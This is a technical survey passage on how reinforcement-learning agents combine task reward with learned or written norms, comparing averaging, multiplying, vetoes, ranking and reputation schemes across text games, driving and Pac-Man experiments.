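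Suppose a character in a text game needs medicine and can steal it or pay for it. The reward policy $\pi_R$ steals with probability 90%. The designer converts the norm model's scores into probabilities $\pi_N$ over the same two actions and then has to merge the two sets. One option is to average them, with a trade-off weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_R(a) + \alpha\,\pi_N(a)$$

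The other is to multiply them and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\pi_R(a)\,\pi_N(a)}{\sum_b \pi_R(b)\,\pi_N(b)}$$

The table shows how often the character steals under each rule, with $\alpha = 0.5$ for the average.

| Norm model's probability of stealing | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no preference) | 70% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 45% | 0.9% |
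| 0 | 45% | 0 |

The average can never fall below $(1-\alpha)\,\pi_R(a)$, which is 45% here, even if the norm model gives stealing zero probability. Averaging amounts to tossing a coin at each step to decide which policy acts. A character that steals 45% of the time will almost certainly steal at least once in ten chances. Multiplying the probabilities instead lets the norm model rule out an action by giving it zero probability.

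In the top row, the norm model has no preference, so the product leaves the reward policy unchanged, but the average moves it towards random choice. An averaged agent therefore loses task reward even when no norm is at stake.

The veto is absolute only when the norm model gives an action a probability of exactly zero, which neural networks seldom output. If the reward policy stole 99.99% of the time and the norm model gave stealing 0.1%, the product would still steal 91% of the time. Multiplying the policies can also leave the agent stuck if the norm model wrongly rules out the only action that advances the task, whereas an agent that averages them will eventually take that action.

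Griffith and colleagues, who introduced policy shaping, multiplied the action probabilities derived from reward and from human feedback, because multiplication is the optimal way to combine independent evidence about the same question, in their case which action is best for the task. A reward policy and a norm model answer different questions, so that proof does not apply to them. The better reason to multiply is that it lets the norm model veto an action. Griffith and colleagues also tested an older method that follows the human feedback with some probability, much as averaging does. It did worse than multiplying in all eight of their tests, although the two methods also interpreted the feedback differently.

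The best policy for an agent held close to an anchor is also a product, but that agent's Q-values include future penalties. Q-values learned from task reward alone omit these penalties, so a shaped agent can plan egocentrically, as the Pac-Man orchestrator does. For example, the character may walk to the pharmacy because it expects to steal, then be unable to steal or pay.

### Norm models that learn from text

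This line of work has relied less on demonstrations. Its norm models are mostly classifiers trained on stories or labelled sentences to tell acceptable from unacceptable behaviour.

Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, used *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip. In each strip Gallant behaves properly and Goofus does not, so the characters' names serve as labels. They took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the names with pronouns, and fine-tuned the language model BERT on half of them. The model classified 90.8% of the other half correctly. Twenty people given the same task averaged 81.8%.

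The classifier was much less reliable outside the comic. On plot summaries from a 1920s handbook for writers, it reached 74.1% accuracy with no further training. Judging from the precision and recall, about three quarters of those summaries had the same label, so always guessing that label would have done about as well. On science fiction plots, the best model reached 73.1%, about ten points better than guessing. Further training on each new set of texts raised accuracy to between 84% and 87%.

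Learning from text changes several things:

- The data include wrong actions, labelled as wrong, so the learner does not have to guess why people avoided something.
- There is no demonstrator's task to separate from the norm, so one classifier can serve agents with different jobs.
- Someone has to describe each action in words. This suits text games, where actions are already sentences, better than steering a car.
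- A classifier does not know how to do anything. It may rate paying, waiting and leaving the shop as equally acceptable, so an agent that followed it alone would choose among them more or less at random.
- The norms are those of whoever wrote the text, here the editors of an American children's magazine.

Frazier and colleagues add that their classifier processes one sentence at a time, so it misses anything earlier in the story that would change the judgement.

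### Three small worlds

In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) used the comic-strip classifier to guide agents in three text worlds. In Playground World, a child gets ready for a match and can help or annoy teammates along the way, but neither affects the task reward. In Superhero World, the hero can stop a bank robbery peacefully or take a shorter, violent route. In Clerk World, a postal worker earns reward for stamping forms, and one form stops earning reward each time the worker helps a customer.

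The classifier gives each action two scores, $L_{\text{norm}}$ for acceptable and $L_{\neg\text{norm}}$ for unacceptable. The researchers compared three ways of using them, all during training:

1. Multiply the task reward by $L_{\text{norm}}$.
2. Multiply the task reward by the difference, $L_{\text{norm}} - L_{\neg\text{norm}}$.
3. Leave the reward alone and multiply the agent's own raw score for each action by that difference, before converting the raw scores into probabilities. This is their form of policy shaping.

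In Playground World and Superhero World, every agent reached the maximum task reward. An agent trained on task reward alone favoured the violent route in Superhero World. The agents with altered rewards almost always chose the peaceful one, and the shaped agent chose it more often than not, though inconsistently.

The ranking reversed in Clerk World. The agents with altered rewards hardly ever helped anyone, while the shaped agent helped often but earned only about 40% of the best task score. Al Nahian and colleagues think the norm signal was too small to make up for the lost forms. A simpler explanation may be that the formulas multiply the task reward by the norm score. Helping a customer earns no task reward, so the agents with altered rewards gained nothing by helping, whatever the norm score.

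The shaping rule also has a flaw, because raw scores can be negative. If the agent's raw score for helping is −2 and the norm difference is +2, their product is −4, and the agent becomes less likely to help. Multiplying probabilities avoids this, since it corresponds to adding raw scores.

Al Nahian and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour as "perceived as being more normative", but they did not ask anyone to rate it. They labelled the actions themselves and counted how often each agent took the ones labelled normative. The 50 crowd workers only wrote descriptions of the actions as input for the classifier.

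Those descriptions mattered a great deal. On average, the classifier rated shooting the robbers as slightly more acceptable than not shooting them (0.32 against 0.29), and walking south as less acceptable than not doing so (0.28 against 0.37). In Superhero World, agents were also trained on three different sets of descriptions of the same actions. With two of the sets, the agent strongly preferred peaceful actions, and with the third it mixed peaceful and violent ones.

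### The artificial conscience

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* used richer games, 25 commercial text adventures from the 1980s. A team of students spent six months reading 400,000 lines of source code and labeling morally relevant outcomes with a severity from 1 to 3. In expert playthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earned reward were immoral by these labels.

The method, called an artificial conscience, lowers the Q-value of any action that a classifier finds immoral:

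$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{1}[f(a) > \tau]$$

Here $f(a)$ is the classifier's immorality score, $\tau$ is a threshold, and the last term is 1 if the score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. The penalty size $\gamma$, which the researchers set to 10, is not the discount factor. If the agent draws actions in proportion to $e^{Q}$, subtracting 10 makes a flagged action about 22,000 times less likely relative to the others. The conscience is therefore a multiplying rule that comes close to a veto, and it leaves the relative probabilities of unflagged actions unchanged.

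The immorality score below adds up the severity of the harm that the agent does to others in an episode.

| Method | Immorality | Share of the game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No conscience | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty in the reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Q-value penalty proportional to the classifier's score | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Conscience with a threshold | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Conscience given the true labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

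The conscience reduced immorality by 39% with almost no loss in task performance. The paper's text gives 64%, but its averages do not support that figure. A penalty proportional to the score led to more immorality and worse task performance, because the classifier's noise affected every choice. With the true labels, immorality nearly disappeared, so the classifier's errors were the main limitation. It answered only 63.4% of a hard set of moral questions correctly.

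However, these agents completed less than 4% of their games. The expert playthroughs avoided most needless harm but still scored 14.12 on immorality, so finishing a game seems to require some immoral actions. An agent that gets stuck near the start rarely has to choose between making progress and avoiding such actions, so the loss in performance may not stay small for a more capable agent.

The labels are also open to dispute. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), crowd workers were shown 210 labelled situations in context and agreed with the good-or-bad label 67% of the time.

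Ammanabrolu and colleagues also tried applying norms earlier, to the list of actions the agent considers. A small language model learned to propose actions, mostly from records of people playing other text games. A larger model of everyday moral judgements estimated how likely each recorded action was to be bad, and likely bad actions counted for less in the small model's training. The agent then learned, from task reward alone, to choose among the proposals. It scored 1.26 on their harm measure, compared with 1.48 for the artificial conscience, and completed slightly more of the games (3.76% against 3.39%). Adding policy shaping made the agent slightly worse on both measures. Adding a penalty to the reward instead raised harm to 1.53 and cut completion to 2.45%.

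This approach combines human records, which supply competent actions, with a norm model trained on judgements, which filters out bad ones. But the filter has to be in place before the agent trains, so changing the norms means retraining both the proposer and the agent.

### Blending after training

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, left the trained agent unchanged and combined it with a norm classifier only during play. They used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games in which the player picks from a list of choices, and harms such as deception, stealing and killing are labeled. They selected ten of its test games and trained one reward-seeking agent for each.

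Their classifiers learned from labelled scenes in other games, with a separate classifier for each kind of violation. Let $C(a)$ be a classifier's raw score for the presence of a violation in action $a$. For an agent meant to avoid that violation, the blended policy is

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{e^{Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)}} + \alpha\,\frac{e^{-C(a)}}{\sum_b e^{-C(b)}}$$

Mujtaba and colleagues average the two policies, citing Griffith and colleagues, although the original method multiplied them. They compared the blend with an agent trained with an artificial conscience. In the table, points are a percentage of the maximum in each game, and 100 violations is the average for random play.

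| Agent | Points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained on task reward | 29.7 | 162 |
| Blend, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 19.2 | 106 |
| Blend, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 15.6 | 100 |
| Blend, $\alpha = 0.8$ | 13.0 | 96 |
| Classifier alone, $\alpha = 1$ | 11.9 | 95 |
| Conscience during training | 27.7 | 106 |

Mujtaba and colleagues claim "superior alignment" for their approach and say that the even blend removes 62 points of violations, but random play removes just as many. Training on task reward raised the score 17.7 points above random play. The agent with a conscience kept 89% of that gain, while the even blend kept about 20%. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the blend matched the conscience on violations but scored 8.5 points lower, so the conscience was clearly better on these totals. Blending a classifier at the same weight into the agent that already had a conscience lowered its score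 from 27.7 to 18.3 and its violations by less than 2.

The classifiers also caused little of the fall in violations. In a second version of the experiment, the classifiers favoured violations. At $\alpha = 0.2$, that agent scored 19.3 points and committed 108 violations, nearly the same as the agent steered away from violations. Blending in either direction weakened the reward policy, which reduced the violations that came from pursuing points. This may be because converting Q-values into probabilities flattens the agent's preferences when its Q-values are close together.

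The classifiers clearly affected the kind of violation they targeted. Each blended agent avoided only one kind, and the totals in the table average over ten such agents. At $\alpha = 0.8$, the agent steered away from deception scored 71 on that measure, while the agent steered towards it scored 159. Even the half-and-half blend had fewer violations of the targeted kind than the conscience in all ten categories, for example 79 against 98 for deception. But this compares ten agents that each avoided one kind of violation with a single agent that avoided all of them at once. The method might still be useful for suppressing a single behaviour in an agent that cannot be retrained.

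Part of the drawback comes from false alarms. The classifiers caught about 90% of violations on average, but violations are rare, so most warnings were wrong. Judging from the published scores, only about one in nine warnings about killing was correct, and about one in 75 warnings about unfairness. Mujtaba and colleagues accept this because they consider a missed violation worse than a needless warning. A needless warning still makes the agent less likely to choose a harmless action, which may be the one that advances the story.

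The results vary greatly between games. The reward-trained agent's killing score averaged 162, with a standard deviation of 190 over the ten games. The agent differed statistically significantly from the blended agents on most kinds of violation, but not on stealing, spying or trespassing. The researchers did not report such a test against the agent with a conscience.

### When one violation replaces another

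Mujtaba and colleagues found that killing, physical harm, stealing and the pursuit of power tended to rise and fall together, so steering an agent away from one often reduced the others. Deception and spying tended to move in the opposite direction from killing and physical harm. The researchers attribute this to the games' choices, which often make lying the alternative to violence.

An agent steered only against deception may therefore become more violent. Preventing this requires deciding which violation is worse, but the method gives equal weight to every violation it targets. The correlations are also specific to these games. In an office, for instance, lying and stealing might occur together.

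The more recent *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the small classifiers with a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which checks each action for 13 kinds of violation at once. In every scene, the agent can also fall back on the action with the fewest labelled violations. In one MACHIAVELLI game, *Pendragon Rising*, an agent that always took the fallback committed no violations in ten runs of 100 steps and still earned an average reward of 250. Every scene it reached must therefore have offered at least one action without a violation. That won't be true in all the games, because Mujtaba and colleagues found scenes where every option broke some norm.

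### The same control works in both directions

The main practical advantage of a norm model outside the agent is that it is easy to replace. It is just as easy to remove or reverse. Mujtaba and colleagues showed that blending could undo much of what an agent had learned from a conscience during training. The effect was strong for deception and killing and weak for unfairness and trespassing. They present this as a way to correct norms that are mistaken or don't apply in a new setting. For example, fighting is a violation in most places, but not in a boxing match.

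Whoever controls the agent's final choice of action can also steer it for worse purposes. Frazier and colleagues warned that swapping the labels in their data would produce a model that favours bad behaviour. Training norms into the agent does not remove this risk, because the researchers reversed the conscience of agents trained that way. Protection has to come from controls on the action-selection step, such as restricting who can change it and recording every change to the norm model or its weight.

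## What if some norms may never be traded for reward?

A trade-off weight determines how much breaking a norm counts against task reward, so a large enough task reward can outweigh a violation. Increasing the weight makes violations rarer but does not rule them out. Ethical embedding can compute a weight large enough that no reward in a finite environment outweighs a violation, but the designer has to know that environment in advance. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, points out that if task reward has no upper limit, no penalty guarantees compliance.

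Alcaraz also rejects multiplying the task reward by zero after a violation. An agent facing a loss could then erase it by breaking a norm, and a second violation would add no further penalty.

### Forbidding and ranking

A designer can instead forbid violations outright, so that the agent looks for the policy that performs the task best among those that satisfy the norms. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) states the problem this way. The other common approach is to rank the norms above the task, so that task reward only decides between policies that satisfy the norms equally well.

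Alcaraz gives the example of a self-driving taxi picking up a passenger in a city. The speed limit is 50 km/h, and the taxi may not stop on the road because there is a parking spot nearby.

| Action | Expected task reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

Under a ban or a ranking, the taxi drives on at 50 km/h. With a penalty of 30 points per violation, it would stop on the road, because stopping would score 70 points after the penalty and driving on would score 60.

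When every option breaks a norm, a ban leaves the agent with no allowed action, while a ranking lets it choose the option with the fewest violations. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a filter that removes forbidden actions at each step and falls back on a "lesser evil" when no allowed actions are left.

Alcaraz objects that such a filter can approve an action that is legal now but makes a later violation unavoidable. For example, a car may legally enter a junction and then be unable to leave because the exit is blocked. An agent trained only on task reward also hasn't learned which illegal action leads to the least trouble afterwards. Neufeld's dissertation concludes that the filter works best when combined with training that punishes violations.

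### Written rules and a reputation

Bans suit norms that people can write down exactly. *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) uses bans for safety and legal rules and learns social norms from recorded behaviour. For each state, the written rules give a set of permitted actions, and a model trained on the records gives a set of socially normal ones. If the agent picks an action the rules forbid, the system carries out the closest permitted action instead. The agent may depart from the learned norms, but this lowers its reputation $w$, a number between 0 and 1 that scales its task reward.

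The update works as follows:

1. The system measures the distance $d$ from the chosen action to the nearest action in each set.
2. It converts each distance into an alignment score, $\max\{(\tau - d)/\tau,\ 0\}$. The score is 1 for an action inside the set and 0 for one that is at least $\tau$ away.
3. It takes the lower of the two scores, $\delta_t$.
4. It updates the reputation:

$$w_{t+1} = \min\big\{\,w_t + \alpha\,(e^{w_t} - 1) + 0.001,\ \ \delta_t\,\big\}$$

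A violation therefore lowers the reputation to $\delta_t$ at once, while good conduct restores it gradually, at a speed set by the parameter $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 10$, an agent's reputation rises from zero to 1 in four steps, with values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.13 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the same recovery takes 45 steps, and the reputation is only about 0.07 after 22 steps.

The updated reputation $w$ then scales the task reward $r$. If $r$ is zero or positive, the agent receives $w\,r$, and if it is negative, the agent receives $(2 - w)\,r$.

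At a reputation of 1, rewards stay the same. At 0, gains disappear and losses double, so an agent cannot escape a loss by breaking a norm.

Because the reputation multiplies the task reward, making every reward a thousand times larger would not change which policy is best, whereas a fixed penalty would then have almost no effect. But an agent can still gain by violating a social norm if the reward arrives after its reputation has recovered. An agent whose reputation is already near zero also loses little by breaking another norm, because this only delays its recovery.

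The reputation can fall even when the agent has no better choice. If all the recorded drivers exceed the speed limit on a road, no action satisfies both the law and the learned norm, so the system makes the agent obey the law and then lowers its reputation for doing so.

### Crossing the lawn

Varys and colleagues use a grid of 49 squares, nine of them lawn, to illustrate the effect of $\alpha$. The agent loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at the goal. The written rule is to stay on the grid, and for this example they assumed a social norm of keeping off the lawn. The table gives the discounted return of three routes.

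| $\alpha$ | Steps to recover | Straight across the lawn | Less serious trespass | Around the lawn | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 | Straight across |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 | Less serious trespass |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 75 | 67 | Less serious trespass |
| 2 | 7 | −5 | 73 | 67 | Less serious trespass |
| 1.6 | 8 | −7 | 73 | 67 | Less serious trespass |
| 1.2 | 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 | Around |
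| 1 | 10 | −8 | 6 | 67 | Around |

On the straight route, the agent reaches the goal soon after it leaves the lawn. With $\alpha = 10$, its reputation has recovered by then, and it collects the full 100 points. With $\alpha = 5$, its reputation is only 0.26, so it collects 26.

The route around the lawn is worth 67 at every value of $\alpha$ because it never damages the reputation. A designer can therefore lower $\alpha$ until the route without violations is the best. This search is harder where some violations are unavoidable, because slow forgiveness then reduces the reward for everything the agent does afterwards. The right $\alpha$ also depends on distance. If the goal were much further from the lawn, an agent with $\alpha = 1.2$ would have time to recover its reputation on the way, and trespassing could again be the better choice.

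### Crossing the junction

Varys and colleagues then tested HAVA in a traffic simulator. A car has to cross a junction where a vehicle from another direction has priority. It chooses its speed about 220 times in 22 seconds and earns more reward the faster it drives. The written rules are a 50 km/h limit and the simulator's own model of safe driving, which replaces any dangerous speed with the closest safe one. For the social norms, the researchers trained a network on simulated drivers with varying top speeds and accelerations to predict the normal range of speeds at each moment. They set $\tau$ to 1 km/h.

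They compared HAVA with a version that had only the written rules and one that had only the learned norms.

| | Time steps to finish | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated human drivers | 217–225 | Stop to let the other vehicle pass |
| HAVA, $\alpha$ = 10 or 0.5 | about 200 | Faster than the human drivers |
| HAVA, $\alpha$ = 0.1 | 225 | Waits about as long as the human drivers |
| Written rules only | about 150 | Accelerates abruptly to avoid having to wait |
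| Learned norms only | about 160 | Accelerates like the human drivers, then crosses without stopping |

With $\alpha = 0.1$, HAVA's speed differed from the human drivers' by 0.8 km/h on average. The two sets of speeds did not differ significantly (p = 0.42), while the speeds of both partial versions differed clearly from the human drivers'.

The agent with only the learned norms drove through the junction, although the drivers in its data had stopped there, and it sometimes exceeded the speed limit, as they did. Varys and colleagues explain that a method based on data alone cannot distinguish mandatory norms from optional ones. Even with a recovery time of 45 steps, this agent gave up its reputation to cross sooner, which shows that an agent can still trade reputation for reward. The researchers had switched off the simulator's safety checks for this run. In full HAVA, those checks make a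 dangerous crossing impossible whatever the agent has learned.

The close match with human driving is weaker evidence than it looks. The "human" drivers were programs that followed the same model of safe driving that supplied the written rules, so the rules and the data rarely conflicted. The researchers also tried several values of $\alpha$ to find one that brought the finishing time into the human range. They add that HAVA treats any lawful behaviour in the data as acceptable, however rare or antisocial, and suggest that a future version could account for how common each behaviour is.

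### Obligations learned from demonstrations

In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little (2025) learn the bans from demonstrations. If every demonstrator took the same action in a state, that action is obligatory there. If they took different actions, those actions are permitted and all others are forbidden. The agent must take obligatory actions and uses reinforcement learning only where it has a choice.

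They tested the method in a simulated supermarket where a shopper has to find the baskets while obeying norms such as not bumping into walls or shelves. The demonstrations came from a reinforcement-learning agent that had lost 50 points for each violation in training. From 1,000 of its trips, the method derived an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 squares where the shopper could be on the way to a basket. An agent bound by these obligations completed the task nearly every time from the start of training and violated no norms. An ordinary agent needed about 1,500 practice episodes to do well.

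The speed comes mostly from copying, since the agent had no decision to make on 80% of the squares. The comparison also leaves out the 2,500 episodes it took to train the demonstrator, which human demonstrators would not need.

The absence of violations is a stronger result, but it needs several assumptions:

- Every demonstrator obeys the norms. If one shopper leaves without paying, leaving without paying becomes permitted.
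- The state includes everything that the norms depend on. In the basket test it was only the shopper's position, which is not enough for a norm about keeping a distance from other shoppers.
- Every action has its intended effect. If somebody pushes the agent onto a square that no demonstrator visited, all its actions there are forbidden.

For the last problem, Scheutz and Little suggest that the agent could recover by consulting more general norms or a language model.

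A mistaken norm also becomes binding. In the earlier example, all ten people walking from the station to the market took the main road, so this method would make the road obligatory and forbid the hill path as well as the footbridge. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligatory" action may simply be the best one. Alcaraz gives the example of a person who takes the lift to the tenth floor, which does not mean the stairs are forbidden. A wrongly inferred ban removes an option however much the agent would gain from it, whereas a wrongly inferred penalty would only reduce the agent's reward.

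New demonstrations can correct such mistakes, since the agent stops treating a route as obligatory once a single shopper takes another. The agent may then outperform every demonstrator, for example by combining one shopper's quick route to the baskets with another's quick route to the checkout.

Scheutz and Little also derive more general obligations by comparing trips with different shopping lists. From two trips, their algorithm inferred that a shopper must at some point get a basket, put food in it, pay and leave. Only paying is clearly a norm, since the other steps describe the task that both shoppers were doing.

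### Counting violations separately

Research on ranking norms above reward has mostly used hand-written norms, which avoids errors in learning the norms and isolates the effect of ranking. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), Neufeld gave an agent a second reward signal that is negative whenever an action breaks a norm. Alcaraz's agent likewise learns two Q-values for each action, $Q_R$ for task reward and $Q_V$ for violations, where each violation counts as −1. It keeps the actions with the highest $Q_V$ and, from those, picks the one with the highest $Q_R$.

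No amount of task reward can override $Q_V$, but $Q_V$ is only an estimate. Suppose two routes are equally lawful, but the agent has learned violation values of −0.001 and −0.002 for them. Under strict ranking, the agent rejects the second route even if it yields ten times as much reward. Errors can also make a risky action look safe. Discounting adds another distortion. With a discount factor of 0.9, two violations ten steps from now count as 0.70, so the agent prefers them to one violation now. Alcaraz recommends a discount factor of 1 for violations whenever the task has a fixed end.

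One remedy for near-ties is to ignore differences in expected violations that fall within a set margin. In Alcaraz's example, action $a$ has no expected violations and a reward of 10, while action $c$ has 0.2 expected violations and a reward of 15. Under strict ranking, the agent picks $a$, but with a margin of 0.3 it can pick $c$. In one test, a taxi with a margin of 1 took a shortcut over the pavement that a taxi using strict ranking did not take.

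The margin applies again at every step, so it does not limit the total. A taxi with a margin of 1 could break one rule at each of ten junctions. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the tolerance over whole policies instead:

$$\Pi_i = \Big\{\pi \in \Pi_{i-1} : \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{i-1}} J_i(\pi') - J_i(\pi) \le \epsilon_i\Big\}$$

Here $\Pi_0$ contains all policies, $J_i(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on objective $i$, and $\epsilon_i$ is the tolerance for that objective. If the first objective counts violations and $\epsilon_1 = 0.3$, the chosen policy has at most 0.3 more violations per episode than the best possible policy, on average.

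Learning such a policy is difficult. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) note in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that earlier methods had no theoretical guarantees, because the usual way of calculating a state's value from the next state's value does not apply. One reason it does not apply is that the agent needs to know how much of its tolerance it has already used, and the current state doesn't include that information. Tercan and Prabhu also report that some of these methods fail to reach the goal.

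Ranking also does not stop an agent from exploiting exceptions. In one of Alcaraz's tests, the taxi was allowed to speed in the evening with a passenger on board. The agent learned to wait for the evening, then pick up its passenger and speed, without violating any norm.

### Restraining bolts

Counting violations is harder when a norm covers a stretch of time, such as "reach the market before sunset". A restraining bolt expresses such norms as formulas in temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events. A small automaton tracks each formula and records, for instance, that the agent has left home but not yet reached the market. The original version rewarded the agent for satisfying a formula.

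Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, penalized violations instead of rewarding compliance. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) explains why, using the rule that cars must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. Logically, a car also satisfies this rule when there are no pedestrians. An agent that earns points for satisfying the rule can therefore collect them on an empty road, and may delay finishing its trip to collect more.

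Designers still had to find the penalties by trial and error. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025), the designer ranks the norms and an algorithm computes the smallest penalties that enforce the ranking, using the convex-hull method from ethical embedding. The researchers proved that any policy optimal under these penalties minimizes violations in the order of the ranking, then maximizes task reward among the policies that remain.

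The proof covers finite environments and a discounted count of violations. It also assumes that the agent finds an optimal policy and that somebody has correctly labelled the events that break each norm. If the norms never conflict, one policy minimizes violations of all of them, so no ranking is needed.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated merchant who gathers wood and ore to sell at a market. The top norm was to reach the market before sunset, and the second was to avoid dangerous areas, although the only way to the market ran through one. With the second norm alone, the merchant circled near home until time ran out. With both, it crossed the dangerous area it could not avoid and kept out of another where it could have gathered more resources.

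The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, even though the deadline norm was more important. This is probably because selling goods already rewards the merchant for reaching the market. A designer who set penalties by importance alone could easily get such a case wrong.

Ranked penalties can also specify what to do after a violation, which a simple ban cannot. In another test, the merchant had to hand over its goods if bandits attacked it in a dangerous area. When the researchers forced it through one such area, it gave up its goods and avoided the next dangerous area.

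Because the agent learns separate Q-values for each norm, the designer can suspend a norm without retraining. The remaining Q-values are still based on how the agent acted with every norm in force, so the adjusted policy may not be optimal.

### From a strict ranking to a weaker one

Computing the penalties for the merchant's two norms took about 2.5 hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory, so the method does not scale to large environments. Strict ranking would also keep a self-driving car in its garage to avoid collisions, just as ethical embedding keeps the delivery robot in its depot.

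Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, address both problems. They try many combinations of penalties, train agents on each, and keep the combination with the highest score

$$\zeta = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{G}{r_{\max}}\right] + \sum_i b^{\,k_i}\, \mathbb{E}[f_i]$$

Here $G$ is the agent's return, $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible return, $f_i$ is the share of possible violations of norm $i$ that the agent avoided, and $k_i$ is the norm's rank, with higher numbers for more important norms. The researchers used $b = 10$, so with two norms the coefficients are 100 for the top norm, 10 for the second and 1 for task reward. A one-point drop in compliance with the top norm is acceptable if compliance with the second rises by more than ten points. A very large $b$ restores the strict ranking. In their tests, raising $b$ improved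 compliance with the top norm only slightly and made compliance with the second much worse.

This makes the norms tradeable again, but at rates that the designer states openly.

They tested the method on a small Pac-Man maze. One norm forbade eating ghosts, but a higher-ranked norm required Pac-Man to eat one before scoring 100 points. They trained agents with two standard methods: deep Q-learning, which estimates Q-values with a neural network, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly.

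| Norms | Training method | Ghosts eaten per game | Games without the required early ghost | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Deep Q-learning | 3.71 | – | 84% | 1,490 |
| Eat no ghosts | Deep Q-learning | 0.009 | – | 93% | 869 |
| Eat no ghosts | PPO | 0.005 | – | 89% | 839 |
| Eat one early, otherwise none | Deep Q-learning | 0.09 | 41% | 18% | 44 |
| Eat one early, otherwise none | PPO | 1.03 | 4% | 82% | 909 |

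With the single norm, violations fell to about one in every 100 to 200 games, but the method does not guarantee that they will reach zero. A player who eats no ghosts can score at most 995 in this maze, so most of the drop in score comes from the norm itself.

With conflicting norms, the result depended heavily on the training method. The PPO agent ate the one required ghost and rarely ate another, which is correct under the ranking. The deep Q-learning agent did badly at both following the norms and playing the game, though it used penalties that the researchers had tuned for PPO. When agents had to learn from images of the screen instead of a prepared list of features, training failed for every set of conflicting norms. The researchers blame the delay between missing the early ghost and receiving the penalty, which makes it hard for the agent to connect the two.

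## How much task reward does norm adherence cost under each way of combining?

Almost every experiment so far used its own task and norms, so the results don't show which way of combining loses the least task reward. The rules are easier to compare on one small problem. Suppose an agent makes one trip per episode and can take any of three routes (the numbers in this example are invented).

| Route | Task reward | Norm violations | Share of people who take it |
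|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 2% |
| B | 6 | 1 | 28% |
| C | 5 | 0 | 70% |

The reward policy takes A and the norm policy takes C. The arbitration rule determines what the agent does:

| Arbitration rule | Routes taken | Average task reward | Average violations | Trips with three violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, trade-off weight below 5/3 | A | 10 | 3 | 100% |
| Weighted sum, weight above 5/3 | C | 5 | 0 | 0% |
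| Norms ranked above task reward | C | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| At most one violation per trip | B | 6 | 1 | 0% |
| At most one violation on average | A on a third of trips, otherwise C | 6.67 | 1 | 33% |
| Even mixture of the two policies | A and C, half each | 7.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| KL penalty, weight 2 | A 17%, B 33%, C 50% | 6.20 | 0.85 | 17% |
| KL penalty, weight 1 | A 67%, B 17%, C 16% | 8.52 | 2.18 | 67% |

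Full compliance reduces task reward by 5 points under every rule, because C is the only route without a violation. The rules differ in which compromises they allow and in how they spread violations over trips.

The even mixture amounts to tossing a coin before each trip to choose a policy. Noothigattu and colleagues train their orchestrator to maximize a weighted sum, so if it chose only once per trip, it would learn to choose the same policy every time.

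The KL rows use the agent-relative formula, which multiplies each human frequency by $e^{\text{reward}/\text{weight}}$. With a weight of 2, the scores for A, B and C are about 3.0, 5.6 and 8.5. Halving the weight squares the exponential factor, so the agent usually takes a route that 2% of people take.

An artificial conscience that subtracts 10 from the value of every flagged action would lower A to 0 and B to −4. The agent would then take C on 99% of trips. The penalty is the same for B's single violation as for A's three because the classifier either flags an action or doesn't.

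### Why weighted sums jump

With a trade-off weight of $w$, routes A, B and C are worth $10 - 3w$, $6 - w$ and 5. At $w = 5/3$, A and C are both worth 5 and B is worth 4.33. The agent takes A below that weight and C above it, and no weight makes B the best choice.

The agent never chooses B because avoiding the last violation takes less reward than avoiding each of the first two. Moving from A to B gives up 4 points to avoid two violations, or 2 points each, while moving from B to C gives up only 1 point to avoid the last one. An agent willing to give up 2 points per violation will also give up 1, so it prefers C to B. If B earned 8 points instead, avoiding the first two violations would take 1 point each and avoiding the last would take 3, so the agent would choose B at any weight between 1 and 3.

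A slightly larger weight can therefore reduce an agent's violations from three to none. The Pac-Man orchestrator changed abruptly in this way at a weight of about 0.22.

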